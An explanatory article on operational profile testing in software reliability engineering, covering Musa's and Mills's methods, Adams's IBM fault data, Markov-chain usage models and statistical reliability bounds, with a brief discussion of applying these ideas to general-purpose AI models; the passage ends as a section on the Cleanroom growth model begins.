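# Operational profile testing and whether it carries over to general-purpose AI

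## What is an operational profile, and why did engineers test by expected use?

Operational profile testing is a method for estimating how often software will fail in use. Testers list the kinds of request the software will receive, assign a probability to each, and draw tests at random according to those probabilities. The list with its probabilities is the operational profile. John Musa at AT&T's Bell Laboratories and Harlan Mills at IBM developed the two best-known versions of the method between the 1970s and the 1990s.

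Both men faced the same difficulty. A developer wants to say how often a system will fail in use, but can test only a sample of the uses. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) pointed out that all but the most trivial programs have many orders of magnitude more input combinations than anyone could try. An engineer who loads a bridge with twenty tonnes learns something about how it will bear nineteen, but a software tester cannot safely reason from one input to its neighbours, because a single bit may separate an input that works from one that does not. Musa and Ackerman called system testing as their colleagues practised it "guesswork", and proposed that developers make a statistical claim instead. For example, a developer might claim, at a stated level of confidence, that the software has a probability of at least 0.995 of running for 1,000 processor hours without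 a failure, in an environment that the tester has also described in terms of probabilities.

### Faults, failures and demands

A claim of that kind depends on distinguishing faults from failures, though people often call both "bugs". A fault is a defect in a program. A failure occurs when the system does not do what its users require of it. A fault can remain harmless for years until some use triggers it, and one fault can cause many failures. Lyu, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on software reliability, gives the example of January 15, 1990, when a fault in newly released switching software disrupted a major carrier's long-distance telephone network.

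The remaining terms are easiest to see in a small invented telephone exchange that handles five kinds of call. Its program contains two faults.

| Kind of call | Probability | What the exchange does |
|---|---|---|
| Local call | 0.700 | Connects it |
| Long-distance call | 0.200 | Connects it |
| Call to an engaged number | 0.080 | Plays the engaged tone |
| Call to a forwarded number | 0.019 | Drops the call (fault A) |
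| Three-way call with one forwarded party | 0.001 | Drops the call (fault B) |

A demand is one complete request to the system, here one call to route. The first two columns are the operational profile. The oracle is whatever decides whether an outcome counts as a failure. For the exchange, the specification can serve as the oracle, since the designers wrote down what should happen to each kind of call. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the next demand drawn from the profile fails. It is the sum of the probabilities of the calls that go wrong, here 0.019 + 0.001 = 0.020, or one call in fifty. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period or number of demands under stated conditions. The reliability of this exchange over ten calls is 0.98^10, about 0.82, if the outcome of one call does not affect the next.

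Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the same calculation as a sum over all demands x:

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) × O(x)

P(x) is the probability of demand x in the operational profile, and O(x) is 1 if the oracle counts the outcome as a failure and 0 otherwise. Zhao applies the sum to dangerous failures of safety equipment, but it works for any failure one can define. Suppose the exchange moves, with its code unchanged, to a business district where a tenth of all calls go to forwarded numbers. Its probability of failure on demand rises from 0.02 to about 0.10, so its users see failures about five times as often.

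A conventional program is deterministic, so if it fails on some input, it will fail on that input every time. Its failures in use still have probabilities, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive or in what order. A probability distribution over histories of use therefore produces a probability distribution over histories of failure, even when each run is predictable. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) raised the objection that deterministic software has nothing random to measure, and replied that the statistics come from how the software is used.

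### Adams's data on IBM products

How much the distinction between faults and failures matters in practice became clear from a study that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984. Adams was asking whether customers gain anything by installing fixes before a fault has troubled them. According to Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, he examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each to its origin. He could then sort the faults by how often each one showed itself in use. Cobb and Mills averaged his results over the nine products:

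| Average years of use between failures from one such fault | Share of all faults (%) | Share of the failures a typical user meets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,580 | 28.2 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 18.7 | 4.4 |
| 158 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| 15.8 | 2.5 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 23.7 |
| 1.58 | 0.4 | 30.0 |

About a third of the faults each appeared once in about 5,000 years of use. They could be observed much sooner because use adds up across installations. A product running at 1,000 sites accumulates 5,000 years of use in five years. The mix of rare and common faults was similar in products as different as an operating system, a compiler and a database, with the rarest class making up about 31 to 34 percent of the faults in each.

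Zhao illustrates the consequence with an example. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years contributes 1/5,000 of a failure a year, so removing 100 such faults prevents 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that users trigger every five years prevents 1/5 = 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many. A team that fixed the 100 rare faults could report far more fixes, but its customers would barely notice the difference. Zhao's figures are illustrative, not measured, and they assume that the failure rates of separate faults add up, but Adams's full table supports the same conclusion. The two rarest classes hold 61.6 percent of the faults and account for 2.9 percent of the failures that a typical user meets, while the two most frequent classes hold 1.4 percent of the faults and account for 53.7 percent of the failures.

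A count of faults would measure reliability only if all faults were alike. In that case, Mills and colleagues note, half as many faults would mean half the failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* explains that the failure rate users see depends on the number of faults, which inputs each fault affects, and how often those inputs occur. The failure rate of one fault is the sum of the rates at which users supply the inputs that trigger it. Fault counts are also imprecise. Cobb and Mills observe that if programmers change five places in the code to fix one failure, the records will show five faults found and fixed, although the user saw only one failure.

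The argument has relied heavily on Adams's table, though it is old and small. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, calls the data set tiny but adds that it is still one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. IBM had this information because it charged by machine usage. The exact percentages are specific to IBM's products of that period, but the argument requires only that failure rates differ widely from fault to fault. Cobb and Mills put the spread in complex systems at up to four orders of magnitude.

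### Testing to find faults and testing to measure

If a program has many faults that rarely cause failures and few that often do, what test results can show depends on how the tester chooses inputs. Fault-finding testing uses inputs chosen because they are likely to cause failures, while operational testing estimates reliability using demands sampled from the operational profile. In Cleanroom, the method that Mills and his colleagues developed, operational testing is called statistical usage testing. Musa and Ackerman describe both finding faults and judging reliability as proper functions of system testing, since testers need to discover the conditions under which the software fails, so that programmers can correct it, and to judge whether it already works well enough to pass on to the next stage.

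In the invented exchange, an experienced tester who distrusts odd combinations of features will try a three-way call with a forwarded party early on and find fault B at once. A colleague who draws 100 calls from the profile will miss the fault about nine times in ten, because only one call in a thousand is of that kind. But suppose the first tester tries 50 awkward calls and 30 fail. Her failure rate reflects her skill at choosing awkward calls, so it can't be used to estimate the share of the public's calls that will fail. Her colleague's failure rate can, even though few of the sampled calls fail.

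Zhao compares the difference to that between driving lessons, in which the instructor repeats the manoeuvres the pupil does badly, and the driving test. A tester can combine the two purposes, for instance by testing failure-prone demands more often than they occur and then weighting each result by how often that demand actually occurs. This weighting requires the operational profile, so the tester still has to find out how people use the system.

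Developers care about the severity of failures as well as their frequency. A hospital might use a three-way call with a forwarded party to reach its on-call surgeon, and dropping one such call could matter more than dropping a thousand chats. Musa and Ackerman therefore sort failures into severity classes. Severe but very rare failures will hardly ever appear in a random sample of ordinary size, so fault-finding testing is still needed to find them.

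### Musa at Bell Laboratories, Mills at IBM

Musa published a theory of software reliability in 1975. He was responding to the problem in the subtitle of his article with Ackerman, "When to Stop Testing?" Project managers had a release date and a pile of fault reports but no principled way to decide when to stop. Musa proposed that the developer and the customer agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, on the operational profile and on a tolerable failure rate. Testers then draw demands in the proportions of the profile, record the processor time between failures, and stop when the estimated rate meets the target at the agreed level of confidence. He counted processor time rather than calendar days because, as he and Ackerman put it, "a piece of software that is never executed never fails". The operational profile dates from a 1987 book he wrote with Anthony Iannino and Kazuhira Okumoto.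 In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) recalls that the profile's original purpose was to make tests as realistic as possible, so that the reliability measurements would be realistic too.

Mills had written an unpublished IBM manuscript on the statistical validation of programs as early as 1970. He, Michael Dyer and Richard Linger objected to debugging, the habit of writing a program quickly and then running and patching it until it seems to work. They took the name Cleanroom from hardware manufacture, where the first priority is to prevent defects rather than remove them afterwards. Cleanroom programmers work from a formal specification and argue mathematically, in group review, that each piece of code does what the specification requires. They do not run it. In the later account by Cobb and Mills, a separate certification team, not the programmers, compiles the program and tests it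 with uses drawn at random from the expected distribution. Adams's work also supported the objection to debugging. Cobb and Mills report his finding that the causes of most failures had been introduced during attempts to fix other failures.

Cleanroom kept testing mainly as a way to measure reliability, and the resulting estimate was meant to go to the customer. Mills and colleagues thought a buyer and a seller could write it into a contract, much as accountants certify a bank's net worth. Measuring well also required preventing faults. Cobb and Mills held that the statistics are valid only if the development process is under control. Based on what they admitted was limited experience, they put the tolerable limit at about five fixes per thousand lines of code, compared with 20 to 60 in ordinary projects. Musa's procedure did not require programmers to change how they worked, which made it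 easier to add to a project already under way.

### Two assumptions about use

Musa and Mills both assumed that someone can list a system's uses and that the frequencies of those uses will not change for as long as the reliability estimate has to hold.

For a telephone exchange, the list of possible uses is easy to write because the designers decide what a caller can do. Cobb and Mills could reasonably ask that a specification name every stimulus a system can receive, from people or from other machines, and every response it will produce. It was always less certain that the frequencies of those uses would stay stable. Bishop and Bloomfield explicitly assume this in their model, and think it most likely to be true of simple, mass-produced software whose use averages out over many different applications. Lyu notes that an abrupt change in how people use a program can lower its reliability,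 even though software does not wear out.

A general-purpose model is an AI model, usually a large language model, offered for any task its users bring. No designer has listed those tasks, and it is not obvious what would count as a single task. Zhao points out that a demand such as resolving a billing dispute may take several exchanges, and that rewording a request without altering the task can change how the model behaves. In a telephone exchange, a call-forwarding fault affects every call to a forwarded number, whereas two customers who phrase the same billing dispute differently may get different answers from a model, one of them wrong. Judging whether an output is correct is also less certain, since whether an email's tone is acceptable depends partly on who asked for it.

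The frequencies also differ between users and shift over time. For example, when a provider gives a model a new tool, people may start using the model for a kind of task to which the previous month's profile assigned a probability of zero. Because of this variation, Zhao argues that anyone claiming reliability for a language model must specify the users and conditions of use. A high score on a public benchmark does not provide this information, and many benchmarks are closer to fault-finding tests because their makers chose hard tasks to expose weaknesses. Zhao maintains that the old concepts still apply and that only the modelling has become harder, but he offers this as a research programme, not as a method validated from end to end.

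## How is a usage profile built?

Musa worked from the top down, starting with the organisations that buy a product and dividing its use into smaller groups until each was a task that a tester could run. The Cleanroom engineers mapped the steps a user can take through a program and assigned a probability to each.

### Musa's five levels

In 1993 Musa described how to derive a usage profile in five levels. The customer profile lists the kinds of organisation or person that acquire the system, with each kind's share of all use. The user profile lists the kinds of people who operate the system, who are often not the people who acquired it. The system-mode profile divides use by operating conditions, such as normal running and an emergency, because people behave differently in each. The functional profile lists the tasks users want done, as users would describe them, and developers can draft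 it before the software is designed. Designers may then split or merge these tasks depending on how the program will handle them, and the operational profile lists the resulting tasks.

The probabilities at each level are conditional on the group above, so the developer multiplies them down the levels. For example, suppose a telephone switchboard is sold to hospitals and offices, and only attendants can transfer calls. The developer wants the probability that the next demand is a transfer to an outside line at night.

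| Profile | What the developer finds out | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Hospitals account for 0.3 of all use, offices for 0.7 | |
| User | Attendants make 0.2 of the demands in hospitals and 0.1 in offices | 0.13 |
| System mode | 0.2 of the attendants' demands come at night | 0.026 |
| Functional | Half of those night demands are transfers | 0.013 |
| Operational | One transfer in ten goes to an outside line, which the program handles separately | 0.0013 |

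The 0.13 for attendants adds up the shares from the two kinds of buyer, 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1, and every later figure is a product. The same operation also occurs during the day. If three quarters of the attendants' daytime demands are transfers, the daytime path contributes 0.13 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.0078. The two paths total 0.0091, so a random sample of 1,000 demands would contain about nine transfers to an outside line, one of them at night.

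The multiplication is correct only if the developer measures each share within its own branch. Night attendants might send half their transfers outside, because the internal offices are closed. The night path would then have a probability of 0.0065, five times the figure in the table, which uses the all-day average of one in ten. More levels give a more accurate profile but require more data. A product with one kind of buyer needs no customer profile, and a developer can drop any other level that makes no difference to what people do.

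Musa later shortened the procedure. In the version that his courses taught, which Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, presents as a tutorial, the developer goes through these steps:

1. Identify the initiators, meaning everyone and everything that can start an operation. Customer and user types now serve mainly to help find them. Other systems can be initiators, and so can the product itself when it runs a task on its own schedule.
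2. List the operations that each initiator can start.
3. Have at least one expert for each kind of initiator review the list.
4. Find how often each operation occurs in a given time.
5. Divide each of these rates by the total to get probabilities.

An operation here is a major task that the system performs for an initiator and finishes before handing back control. As a rough rule, Williams counts a task as a separate operation if it involves more than 100 lines of delivered code that no other operation uses, because testing it is then likely to reveal faults that no other test would. Operations should also be short, so that testers can run many of them, and the list should include housekeeping tasks that users never see, such as resetting or cleaning up data. The rule about lines of code depends on different tasks running through different parts of a program, which is one reason the list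 is harder to write for a general-purpose model.

### Fone Follower

Musa's usual teaching example was Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. He changed the name and some details to protect proprietary data. Subscribers phone the service and enter the numbers where they expect to be at different times, and it forwards their voice calls and faxes accordingly. If nobody answers a voice call, it tries the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then voice mail. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, published the full profile:

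| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | 0.10 |
| Subscriber enters phone numbers | 0.10 |
| Audit of a section of the phone number database | 0.009 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 |
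| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

A subscriber would probably describe the first task as forwarding a voice call. The profile divides it into five operations, with a combined probability of 0.74, because the program does different things depending on whether the subscriber has a pager and whether anyone answers. If the service performed 100,000 operations an hour, it would forward 15,000 faxes and add 50 subscribers each hour, and recover from a hardware failure about once every ten hours.

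Testers use the profile twice, first to decide how many test cases to write for each operation. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article on the website StickyMinds, Musa assigned 85 of 500 test cases, or 17 percent, to fax calls. Under the 1999 table, they would get 75, so he evidently used slightly different probabilities in the two publications. The testers then run the cases together, at random times, choosing operations at random with the frequencies in the profile. This is meant to reproduce the way operations overlap and interfere with each other in real service.

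Musa used information about usage only down to the level of the operation. To write an individual fax test, the tester divides each input into classes that the program processes differently, such as numbers inside and outside the local calling area, and picks among the classes with equal probability. If nine in ten forwarded faxes actually go to local numbers, the tests will contain too many faxes to numbers outside the area. Those 85 tests therefore give fax calls the right share of the testing but may not represent the faxes that people send. The tester could correct this by splitting the fax operation in two, but would then have to measure two rates instead of one.

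### Rare operations that matter

Recovery from a hardware failure has a probability of one in a million, so a sample of 500 demands would almost never include it, even though a failed recovery might cut off every subscriber at once.

Musa therefore has testers allot test cases and time according to both how often an operation occurs and how critical it is. They also repeat the tests of all critical operations after each significant change to the software. Williams adds that testers should run every operation at least once unless it is both very rare and not critical.

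Cleanroom teams can also write a separate profile for part of a system's use. *Cleanroom Engineering Handbook* (Kouchakdjian, Hevner and colleagues, 1993), written for engineers at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal, describes how to divide a profile into strata. Each stratum covers one type of user, or one requirement or set of requirements, and has its own probabilities. The engineer removes the parts of the full model that do not concern the stratum and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. A project could build such a profile for only the events after a hardware failure, then draw as many tests from it as the risk justifies.

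Suppose Fone Follower's testers run 50 recoveries and 5 fail. Recoveries make up only one in a million operations, so these failures add just 0.1 × 0.000001, or one failure in ten million operations, to the estimated failure rate for the whole service. The problem would be hard to see in that total, so the testers should also report that about one recovery in ten fails.

### How much work a profile takes

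According to Williams, a typical profile in Musa's method has between 20 and several hundred operations, and each operation takes roughly half a staff hour. That comes to about 10 staff hours for 20 operations and 150 for 300. The work usually takes one to two weeks for a small product and longer for a large one. It takes less time after the first release because most of the list of operations already exists.

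Musa estimated that his whole method, including the profile, adds between 0.1 and 3 percent to the cost of a project, plus up to three staff days of training and planning per person. He taught a course on the method and consulted on it, so he had an interest in the figure being low. The estimate of half an hour per operation also seems to assume that the company already has the usage data. A developer who has to collect the data from customers will need more time.

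### Usage models in Cleanroom

An operational profile in Musa's form treats each demand as a separate draw, but what a person does next often depends on what the program has just done. In *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Whittaker and Thomason (1994) therefore considered a single list of probabilities insufficient for many kinds of software. They proposed a usage model instead, which Whittaker had developed in his 1992 dissertation at the University of Tennessee. The model is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to each of the others. The next move depends only on the present state.

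To build a usage profile, an engineer first lists the program's states, which are conditions that a user can observe and that affect what the user may do next. She then draws an arrow for every input that moves the program from one state to another, and gives each arrow a probability, so that the probabilities of the arrows leaving each state add up to one. The profile also has a starting state, before the user opens the program, and a final state, after the user closes it. Any path from start to finish is a possible session. Testers can generate a test case by taking a random walk along the arrows, choosing each one according to its probability. Because the arrows can form loops, even a small profile can contain an unlimited number of sessions.

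Whittaker and Thomason use the example of a five-item menu, where the user moves the cursor with the arrow keys and selects an item with the Enter key. The first item defines a project, and the next three do nothing until a project exists. The effect of pressing Enter therefore depends on both the cursor position and whether there is a project. Five cursor positions, each with or without a project, give the menu ten states, not counting the other screens or the start and end.

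### A worked chain

As a smaller example, suppose a program opens at a menu. From there, the user makes a query with probability 0.6, makes an update with probability 0.3, or exits with probability 0.1. After each query or update, she returns to the menu.

To generate a test case, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 each time the session reaches the menu. The next step is a query if the number is below 0.6, an update if it is from 0.6 to 0.9, and the exit if it is above 0.9. The draws 0.42, 0.71, 0.15 and 0.93 produce a query, an update, another query and an exit. The probability of this sequence is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0108, or about one in a hundred.

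The mean length of a session follows from a single equation. Let M be the mean number of times a user sees the menu. She sees it once on opening the program and once more after every query and every update. Since 0.6 of menu visits lead to a query and 0.3 to an update,

M = 1 + 0.6M + 0.3M

so 0.1M = 1 and M = 10. The mean session therefore has 10 menu visits, 0.6 × 10 = 6 queries and 0.3 × 10 = 3 updates, followed by one exit.

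This shortcut works because everything passes through the menu. For larger models, Whittaker and Thomason list a general formula. Write n(i, j) for the mean number of times that a session now in state i will visit state j before it ends, counting the present visit if i and j are the same state. Then

n(i, j) = [1 if i = j, otherwise 0] + Σ p(i, k) × n(k, j)

where p(i, k) is the probability of moving from i to k and the sum runs over all states except the final one. To find the queries that follow from the menu, let q = n(menu, query). From the menu the user goes to a query with probability 0.6, which counts as one visit and returns her to the menu with q more to come. With probability 0.3 she goes to an update and returns with q to come. So q = 0.6 × (1 + q) + 0.3 × q, which gives q = 6, as before. A model with hundreds of states produces hundreds of such equations, and a computer can solve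 them together.

The number of menu visits per session varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. One session in ten ends at the first menu, about half have seven visits or fewer, and roughly one in eight has more than twenty. This variation can tempt testers to cheat. Trammell and Poore, in *Experimental Control in Software Reliability Certification*, describe a tester who picks the shortest cases from a randomly generated stack so that he can run as many as possible in the time. His sample no longer represents use, and he would miss any fault that appears only after a long series of updates. They advise testers to run cases in the order the computer generated them.

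The engineer must also decide whether a demand is a whole session or a single step within it. Trammell and Poore define a test case as a complete scenario, for example from picking up a telephone receiver to putting it down, and count it as a failure if anything in it goes wrong. They allow other definitions, such as a single transaction, provided that the choice suits the claim the tester wants to make. The choice affects the result considerably. Suppose every query in the worked chain has a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the rest, and nothing else ever fails. The probability S that a whole session passes satisfies

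S = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.99 × S + 0.3 × S

which gives S = 0.943. The same program fails on 1 percent of queries and on 5.7 percent of sessions, and a customer reading a reliability figure needs to know which one it is.

The rule that the next move depends only on the present state is a simplification. A user who has just made an update may well run a query to check it, but the worked chain gives her a 0.6 probability of a query whatever she did before. The engineer can fix this by splitting the menu into two states, "menu after an update" and "menu otherwise", with different probabilities for each. Whittaker and Thomason similarly made the existence of a project part of each state. But each fact added this way multiplies the number of states, and someone has to find the probabilities for each new state.

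A finished model also helps engineers plan before they run any tests. For their five-item menu, Whittaker and Thomason calculated a mean of 20.1 inputs per session. At five seconds per input, they estimated that testers would need about 21 minutes to reach every state and 63 minutes to use every arrow. Kouchakdjian and colleagues recommend comparing such results with what the engineers know about real use. If the predicted session is twenty steps long but customers report usually finishing in five, the engineers should change the model and recalculate.

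### Where the probabilities come from

The best source for a usage profile is a record of how people used an earlier release. Kouchakdjian and colleagues calculate the probability of each arrow by dividing the number of times users took it by the number of times they left the state where it starts. If the log of an earlier version of the example program showed 5,000 visits to the menu, of which 3,000 led to a query, the probability of a query would be 0.6. A prototype can supply the same kind of record. When a program replaces work that clerks did by hand, their files may show how often each task came up.

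Musa thought engineers worried too much about finding usage data. In his StickyMinds article, he wrote that much of it sits on the business side of a company, where software developers seldom look. A company usually approves a new product only after someone has written a business case, which has to estimate how much customers will use the main features. Marketing staff may also have surveyed customers, or be able to ask them. He added that a profile with errors is still far better than none, though he offered no measurements to support this. Errors in a profile can make reliability estimates inaccurate. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process*, a 1990 report on a large industrial system, attributes a gap between the expected reliability and the reliability measured in a beta test to a difference in operational profile.

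When a product has many different customers, one customer's logs may be a poor guide to how another uses it. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, addressed this at AT&T by dividing the operational profile into a configuration profile, for how customers set up the system, and a usage profile, for what they do with it. This reduced the variety of customers to a set of test environments small enough for a commercial project to run. The environments still had to resemble actual customers closely enough for the test data to be useful.

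When there are no usage records, engineers can imagine how people will use the program. Kouchakdjian and colleagues did this for a menu much like Whittaker and Thomason's, writing eight sensible sessions that together select every menu item. Two of the sessions open the program without a valid project file, and six open it with one. They started every count at 1 so that a possible move missing from the eight sessions would not get a probability of zero. The two ways of opening the program therefore have counts of 3 and 7, which give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7.

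These probabilities reflect the engineers' choice of sessions rather than measurements of use. Six of the eight sessions begin with a valid file because most menu items need one, and the engineers wanted to show every way of reaching each item. Nobody had observed that 70 percent of users open the program that way. The paper nevertheless describes this as a method that engineers can always apply, and often the best one available when there is no explicit information about use.

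Experts can also estimate the rates directly. Williams suggests the Delphi method, in which several experts make separate estimates, see a summary of what the others said, and revise their own until the estimates stabilize. She suggests grouping operations that everyone agrees are rare and giving each the same probability. In *Satellite Control System Testing and Certification*, a worked example in the textbook *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, engineers instead set constraints on the probabilities and then generate numbers that satisfy them. One constraint might be that operators ask for status reports more often than they send commands, which an engineer may know without being able to estimate either rate.

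If nothing is known about usage, the engineer can make every move from a state equally likely. Kouchakdjian and colleagues call this method completely uninformed but say it can still produce an effective test. In their menu example, sessions were modestly longer with equal probabilities, averaging 25.9 inputs against 21.7 with probabilities from the imagined sessions. Using every arrow was expected to take about 9 sessions with equal probabilities, against 17 with the imagined sessions, because imagined users, like real ones, seldom take some of the possible steps. A tester who wants only to find faults might well prefer equal probabilities.

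Equal probabilities can describe use very inaccurately. If the engineer in the worked example had no data, she would give the query, the update and the exit a probability of one third each. The mean session would shrink from 10 menu visits to 3, with one query and one update. If she then modelled simple and advanced queries as separate options, each of the four options would have a probability of one quarter and the mean would rise to 4 visits, although nothing about the users had changed. A modeller who claims to know nothing about the users still makes assumptions about them when she chooses the states.

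Developers can replace such guesses after the first release. Williams recommends adding code to the product that records which operations users run, so that the next profile can start from counts.

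## How does a sample of tests become a claim about reliability?

A tester with a usage profile can draw demands from it at random, run them and count the failures. Her customers want to know how often the software will fail on the demands they make next year, which she has not run. She can estimate this from her sample, just as a statistician estimates the bias of a coin from a few hundred tosses.

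### Tests as coin tosses

The probability of failure on demand, p, is the total probability of all the demands in the profile on which the program fails. Testers can't calculate p directly for a large program, because they would have to run every demand. But if they pick a demand at random according to the profile, the program fails on it with probability p. The share of failures among many demands picked independently in this way is therefore an estimate of p.

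The invented telephone exchange fails on 2 percent of calls. A tester who does not know this and draws 1,000 calls will see about 20 failures, though another 1,000 calls might include 15 or 26. The standard error measures this variation. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of tests. Here it is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) = 0.0044, so about 95 percent of such samples give an estimate between 1.1 and 2.9 percent. She would need 4,000 calls to halve that range.

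The number of different possible calls does not appear in the formula. A thousand random calls give an equally good estimate whether the exchange can receive ten thousand different calls or many billions. This is why operational testing can be used on programs far too large to test exhaustively.

### When every test passes

Careful developers often see no failures at all. The estimate of p is then zero, and so is the estimated standard error, although nobody would conclude from 50 passes that a program never fails. The tester can instead ask how bad the program could be and still have passed. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence, she needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 0.05:

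(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For one failure in 1,000 demands, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.999) is −0.0010005. Their ratio is 2,994.2, so she needs 2,995 tests without a failure. Kouchakdjian and colleagues tabulate the results for other targets:

| Reliability per demand | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
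| 0.95 | 45 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.9999 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,069 | 69,074 |

Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the entries in the 95 percent column are roughly 3/p. Raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent takes only 2.3 times as many tests, but each further nine of reliability takes ten times as many.

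The 95 percent describes the procedure. A program that fails on at least one demand in 1,000 has at most a 5 percent chance of passing all 2,995 tests. This does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the program being tested has a failure rate below one in 1,000. To claim that, the tester has to say how likely she thought the various values of p were before she ran any tests.

### Adding a prior opinion

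Bayesian methods combine such an opinion with the test results. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, worked out formulas that use the results of random tests, the distribution of inputs and prior assumptions about the probability of failure. In the version that Kouchakdjian and colleagues give, the engineer expresses her opinion as two numbers, a and b, which work roughly like a failures and b successes that she has already seen. After n tests without a failure, the estimated probability of failure is

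a / (n + a + b)

Setting both numbers to 1 treats every value of p as equally likely beforehand. After 2,995 passes, the estimate of p is 1/2,997, or about one failure in 3,000 demands. The same prior gives a probability of 0.999^2,996, just under 0.05, that p is above one in 1,000. A tester with no strong prior opinion therefore gets almost the same answer from this method as from the earlier calculation.

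A strong prior opinion changes the estimate. If she sets b to 1,001 because she trusts the programmers, she reaches the estimate of 1/2,997 after only 1,995 tests. In effect, she has credited the program with 1,000 passes that nobody observed. A history of reliable releases from the same team might justify some credit, but no formula gives the right amount. In 1993, Kouchakdjian and colleagues called Bayesian estimation controversial and said that engineers did not generally accept it.

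### Sampling groups separately

Many profiles divide into groups of demands with different failure rates. Suppose that 90 percent of a system's use is routine and fails 0.1 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent is unusual and fails 2 percent of the time. The total is the weighted sum:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0009 + 0.0020 = 0.0029

The system therefore fails on 0.29 percent of demands, and the unusual tenth of its use causes about 69 percent of the failures.

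A plain random sample of 2,000 tests would put only about 200 in the unusual group. A tester who wants to know more about that group can instead run 1,000 tests in each group and expect about 1 failure among the routine demands and 20 among the unusual ones. Her raw failure rate, 21 in 2,000 or 1.05 percent, is more than three times too high. To correct it, she multiplies each result by its group's share of real use divided by its share of the tests, which gives routine results a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and unusual ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is then (1 × 1.8 + 20 × 0.2)/2,000 = 0.0029, or 0.29 percent, which matches the failure rate in real use.

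Extra tests in the failure-prone group improve the overall estimate only up to a point. In this example, the standard error is 0.12 percentage points for a plain random sample and 0.10 for the equal split. If she ran 1,800 of the 2,000 tests in the unusual group, the standard error would rise to 0.20, because only 200 tests would be routine and each failure among them would carry a weight of 9. Someone who wants to find faults might still choose that allocation, but it gives a worse estimate of p than a plain random sample.

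The same weighting lets testers include rare but critical demands. Mills (1993), in *Zero-Defect Software*, proposed test designs with possibly hundreds or thousands of groups, some containing a single important case that testers always run. Where a group has only a finite number of scenarios, Kouchakdjian and colleagues recommend running all of them, which proves the program correct for that group. The group then adds nothing to the estimated probability of failure, and all remaining uncertainty comes from the groups that testers only sampled.

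### After a fault is fixed

The bound of 2,995 tests applies to one version of a program. If test 2,900 fails and a programmer corrects the fault, the testers have a new program that has passed no tests. Mills concluded that they should start again and ignore the earlier results. One of his reasons was Adams's finding that at least 15 percent of fixes introduce a new fault.

Starting the tests again for each new version counts only that version's successes, but it also discards the evidence of earlier failures. Suppose a team submits ten successive versions, each of which still fails once in 1,000 demands. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing 2,995 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. A customer who sees only the successful run has less reason for confidence than a 95 percent confidence level would normally justify.

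A sample project in the handbook by Kouchakdjian and colleagues shows how much a reliability estimate depends on which test results are used. The first version of the program ran 15 random sessions, of which 6 failed in three different ways. After fixes, the second version ran 10 sessions, and 3 failed in one new way. The third version ran 25 sessions without a failure. If the testers pool all 50 sessions and count each kind of failure once, the estimated reliability is 0.92. If they use only the third version's results, it is 1.

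The pooled figure includes two versions that customers won't get. The figure for the third version, which they will get, is too optimistic, because a program that fails in 11 percent of sessions would still pass 25 in a row about one time in twenty.

Kouchakdjian and colleagues therefore add a second check. They build another Markov chain from the moves the tests made and measure how much it differs from the usage model. When the difference is small enough, they treat the tests as a representative sample and consider stopping. In the sample project, they could not calculate one of their two measures until the third version's 23rd session, when its tests had used every arrow in the model. A sample can match the usage model and still be too small to detect rare failures. According to their table, the testers would need 299 passes to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one session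 in 100 fails.

### The Cleanroom growth model

Restarting the tests after every fix took a lot of testing time, and the reliability claims were already demanding. Musa and Ackerman's example, a 0.995 probability of running 1,000 processor hours without a failure, allows on average at most one failure in about 200,000 hours. A tester who relied only on failure-free running would need about 598,000 hours, or 68 years of processor time, to show it with 95 percent confidence. Developers therefore had good reason to look for a way to use results from earlier versions.

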